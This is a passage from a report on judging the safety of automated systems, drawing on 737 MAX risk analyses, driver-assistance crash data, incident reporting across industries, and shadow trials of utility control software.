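Insurance data do not depend on the manufacturer's count. In July 2024, IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported on Nissan and BMW models with and without partial automation. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented more crashes than features such as automatic emergency braking already did.

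Comparing versions of the same model removes many differences between vehicles, and insurers know a good deal about their customers. But claims do not usually record whether the system was on. If owners used it only on easy roads that produce 4% of their claims, halving the crashes there would reduce total claims by only 2%, which would be hard to detect. The studies, which did not cover Teslas, are therefore evidence against a large overall benefit, but they do not rule out a useful one while the system is on.

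Researchers have made closer comparisons for driverless taxis. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. They estimated 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, with an uncertainty range of about 40% to 99%. Even if nobody had died, 56.7 million miles would be enough to show only that the fatal crash rate was below about 5 per 100 million miles, which is several times the human rate. The result is also weak evidence about Autopilot, which relies on a driver to catch its errors, as Waymo's taxis do not.

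NHTSA's review of 467 Autopilot crashes showed how a car and its driver failed together, which none of these rates show. A utility needs both rates and incident reviews before it trusts a supplier's safety record.

### The FAA's decision after the first crash

FAA staff completed a risk analysis of the MAX on December 3, 2018, when only one had crashed, and a review board in Seattle considered it on December 11. The analysis assumed that 1 pilot in 100 would respond wrongly and predicted more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years without a fix. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the predicted toll was over 2,900 deaths, including some people on the ground, even with the emergency order that the FAA had already issued to pilots.

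The short-term risk looked much smaller. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. If about 400 aircraft flew for the eight months until the expected fix in July 2019, they would accumulate some 270 aircraft-years, and the chance of a crash would be about 3%.

A 3% chance of losing an airliner is still roughly 35 times what the limit for catastrophic failures would allow over the same amount of flying. The 3% figure also depended on an assumption about how pilots would respond. If 1 in 10 responded wrongly, the chance rose to about 25%.

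The record so far suggested the analysis was too optimistic. The fleet had grown to about 240 aircraft in 17 months and had accumulated perhaps 170 aircraft-years of service. At the predicted rate, the chance of even one crash by then was under 2%. Of the two crews known to have faced the fault, one had crashed, though the emergency order could have made later crews safer.

The FAA let the MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. On February 14, 2019, less than a month before Ethiopian 302 crashed, FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off".

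Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after both crashes, defended the decision at a hearing in December 2019, saying the agency had not known the root cause. When the FAA issued its emergency order in November 2018, the Indonesian investigation still had almost a year to run. But Dickson later wrote that the FAA had already determined by then that MCAS needed a design change, so the agency knew enough to treat the software as a continuing danger.

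It is unclear who in the FAA's leadership saw the prediction. Ali Bahrami, its top safety official, told committee staff that he knew the method but not the details of this analysis. The FAA did not answer the committee's question about who else had known. A risk estimate is of little use unless it reaches the person who can stop operations. A utility should also decide in advance what level of predicted risk would require a shutdown.

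### The flight-guidance fault reported in 2026

In September 2026, airlines and regulators were dealing with another software fault on the MAX. It affected vertical navigation, the flight management computer function that guides climb and descent. The fault can appear when pilots abandon a landing and then change the planned flight path. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* describes the circumstances as rare and says they involve a precision approach with the autopilot on.

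Pilots may then lose vertical navigation, and the autopilot switches to a simpler mode. This gives them more to do at a busy moment close to the ground. Unlike MCAS, the software does not keep counteracting the pilots' commands.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | WestJet, a Canadian airline, tells Boeing about the fault |
| August 2026 | Boeing tells all 737 operators; the FAA approves the MAX 7 with the affected software |
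| September 26, 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reports the fault, and the FAA announces a review |
| October 2, 2026 | An FAA board finds no safety risk |
| October 20, 2026 | The FAA approves the MAX 10 |
| 2028 | Boeing's original date for a permanent repair |

Boeing is trying to complete the repair sooner than planned, according to The Brussels Times' *Boeing experiences software issues with 737 Max planes* (2026). Meanwhile, it has given airlines procedures for handling the fault. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*, quotes the FAA as saying that pilots keep full control and that "the indications to the flight crew are clear and unambiguous". The agency also issued a non-binding bulletin to airlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet*.

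The FAA's conclusion is plausible, since losing a guidance function is much less dangerous than an unwanted dive. But it again depends on pilots noticing a change and responding correctly. Simulator tests with airline crews who did not expect the fault would be stronger evidence than a judgment about how clear the display is.

Several US airlines were less willing to accept the new software. Southwest and United asked Boeing for new aircraft with an earlier version, according to KSL's *Boeing flags 737 MAX software glitch affecting landing navigation feature, WSJ reports*. Ostrower (2026), in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions*, reports that US carriers had avoided the newer version for years because of other glitches, and relied on one nearly a decade old. Boeing began installing the older software to keep deliveries going (Aviation Week, *Boeing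 Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing*, 2026). The MAX 7 and MAX 10 run only on the new version, according to The Jerusalem Post, so Boeing cannot install the older software on them.

The airlines' preference is a reasonable use of operating experience. The older software has faults too, but pilots have had years to find them and learn to work around them. Utilities often keep old control software for the same reason, though they must also consider whether it still receives security fixes.

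The delay in sharing WestJet's discovery is harder to defend, even if the fault was minor. Other airlines waited about 21 months for a notice from Boeing. Boeing had also waited more than a year to tell the FAA and most airlines about the broken disagreement alert. A large fleet produces evidence quickly, but operators can learn from each other's experience only if someone shares it.

### How different industries report incidents

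The amount an industry learns from an incident depends on what equipment recorded and who can see the data.

| Industry | What investigators usually have | What others can learn | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Flight data and cockpit voice recorders | Official investigators publish a full report | A warning before an accident may not spread in time |
| US cars with driver assistance | Data stored in the car or sent to the maker | NHTSA publishes crash reports, with some details removed | No mileage, and often no detailed vehicle data |
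| US power grids | Control-center records and high-speed recorders at substations | NERC publishes reports on major events and anonymous lessons from others | Small events may receive little analysis |
| US chemical plants | Control-system logs and the owner's investigation | The Chemical Safety Board publishes reports on some serious accidents | Most near-miss reports stay with the owner |

Aviation has the strongest system for investigating accidents. Recorders survive most crashes, so the MAX reports could reconstruct each trim command to the second. International rules also give the country where the aircraft was designed a part in the investigation. Aviation collects confidential reports of less serious events too, and NASA has run the program for the United States since 1976. But reporting did not prevent the Lion Air 610 crash, because the airline acknowledged the report from the captain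 of the aircraft's previous flight only afterward.

Since June 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. The order helps the agency spot patterns, but the public data are much less useful because manufacturers can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the description of the crash and whether the car was within its operating limits. Tesla has routinely done so, and Hill and Parkinson point to these redactions in their account of recent fatal crashes. Without the software version, outsiders cannot tell whether an update fixed a problem.

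NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not collect the miles driven with the automation on, so the reports alone cannot be used to calculate a crash rate. Companies whose cars automatically send them data also learn of more crashes than companies that rely on customer complaints. Tesla may therefore report more crashes than a rival partly because it knows about more of them. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report Level 2 crashes if the only reason for reporting was that a car needed towing. This reduces paperwork but makes later counts harder to compare with earlier ones.

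Grid reporting is better in one important way. US utilities tell NERC how often their protective systems operated in total and how often they operated wrongly, so NERC can calculate a failure rate. Grid recorders have also improved since the 2003 blackout, when investigators spent a lot of time matching records from unsynchronized clocks. NERC now requires synchronized recorders at important points on the grid.

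Owners of hazardous US chemical plants must investigate any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. They must keep the report for five years but do not have to publish it. This protects commercial secrets and may encourage frankness, but operators of other plants with the same valve or software may never hear about the problem.

### Learning with few plants and rare disasters

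Infrastructure operators and regulators can learn about components almost as quickly as their counterparts in aviation, because thousands of relays or inverters may share a design. NERC, for example, found a common flaw in solar inverters after one fire. Operators and regulators cannot learn as quickly about whole plants or regional grids, which are too few and too different from one another. Waiting for several similar blackouts to provide evidence would also be unacceptable.

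Near misses provide more data, if owners study them. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling because the water level in the pressurizer was rising. The reactor was at only 9% power, and they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so the core was undamaged. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants. The company had not done so by March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake in a similar plant running near full power.

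The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now estimates how likely each near miss was to lead to core damage. Ten events that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming an accident provide a much earlier warning than an accident would. But the estimates depend on a model of what could have happened next, so they can miss a path to an accident that nobody included in the model. A rise in reported near misses may also mean that staff have become more willing to report them.

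A utility could count every time a person or a safety system had to stop its automated control software. It should also record how often the software acted, so that it can calculate a rate, and what would have happened without each intervention.

Simulation can supply the rare events that a short record lacks. A utility could simulate 30,000 storms in a few days, with false readings and failed lines, and easily satisfy the 3/n rule. But the result would apply only to the simulator. Boeing's simulator did not reproduce the force on the real trim wheel, and NERC has repeatedly found that models of solar plants did not match the plants' behavior during real faults. Simulation is therefore much better for finding failures than for proving that a system is safe.

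In a trial run without control, the new software receives the same live readings as the existing controller and records the commands it would give, but cannot carry them out. Engineers can then look for dangerous commands and see how the software handles bad sensors, missing data and ordinary maintenance work. This is an inexpensive way to find many faults before they can do harm.

The number of decisions in such a trial can overstate how much the trial proves. The controller in the earlier icing example would make 105,120 decisions in a year, but the 3/n rule requires independent trials, and a day of icing is closer to one test than to 288. A year without a dangerous decision therefore doesn't show that the failure rate is below 1 in 35,000, as it would if every decision were independent. If that kind of icing comes once in 10 years, a year-long trial has about a 90% chance of missing it.

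A trial in which the software controls nothing also cannot show how the plant would react to its commands. Each command would change the next readings, and MCAS became most dangerous when it and the pilots repeatedly responded to each other. Such a trial also cannot show how closely operators would watch the software if it were in charge. The next step should therefore be to give the software a small range of control over equipment the plant can do without, with the old controller ready to take over. The owner should widen that range only after testing the software with false inputs.
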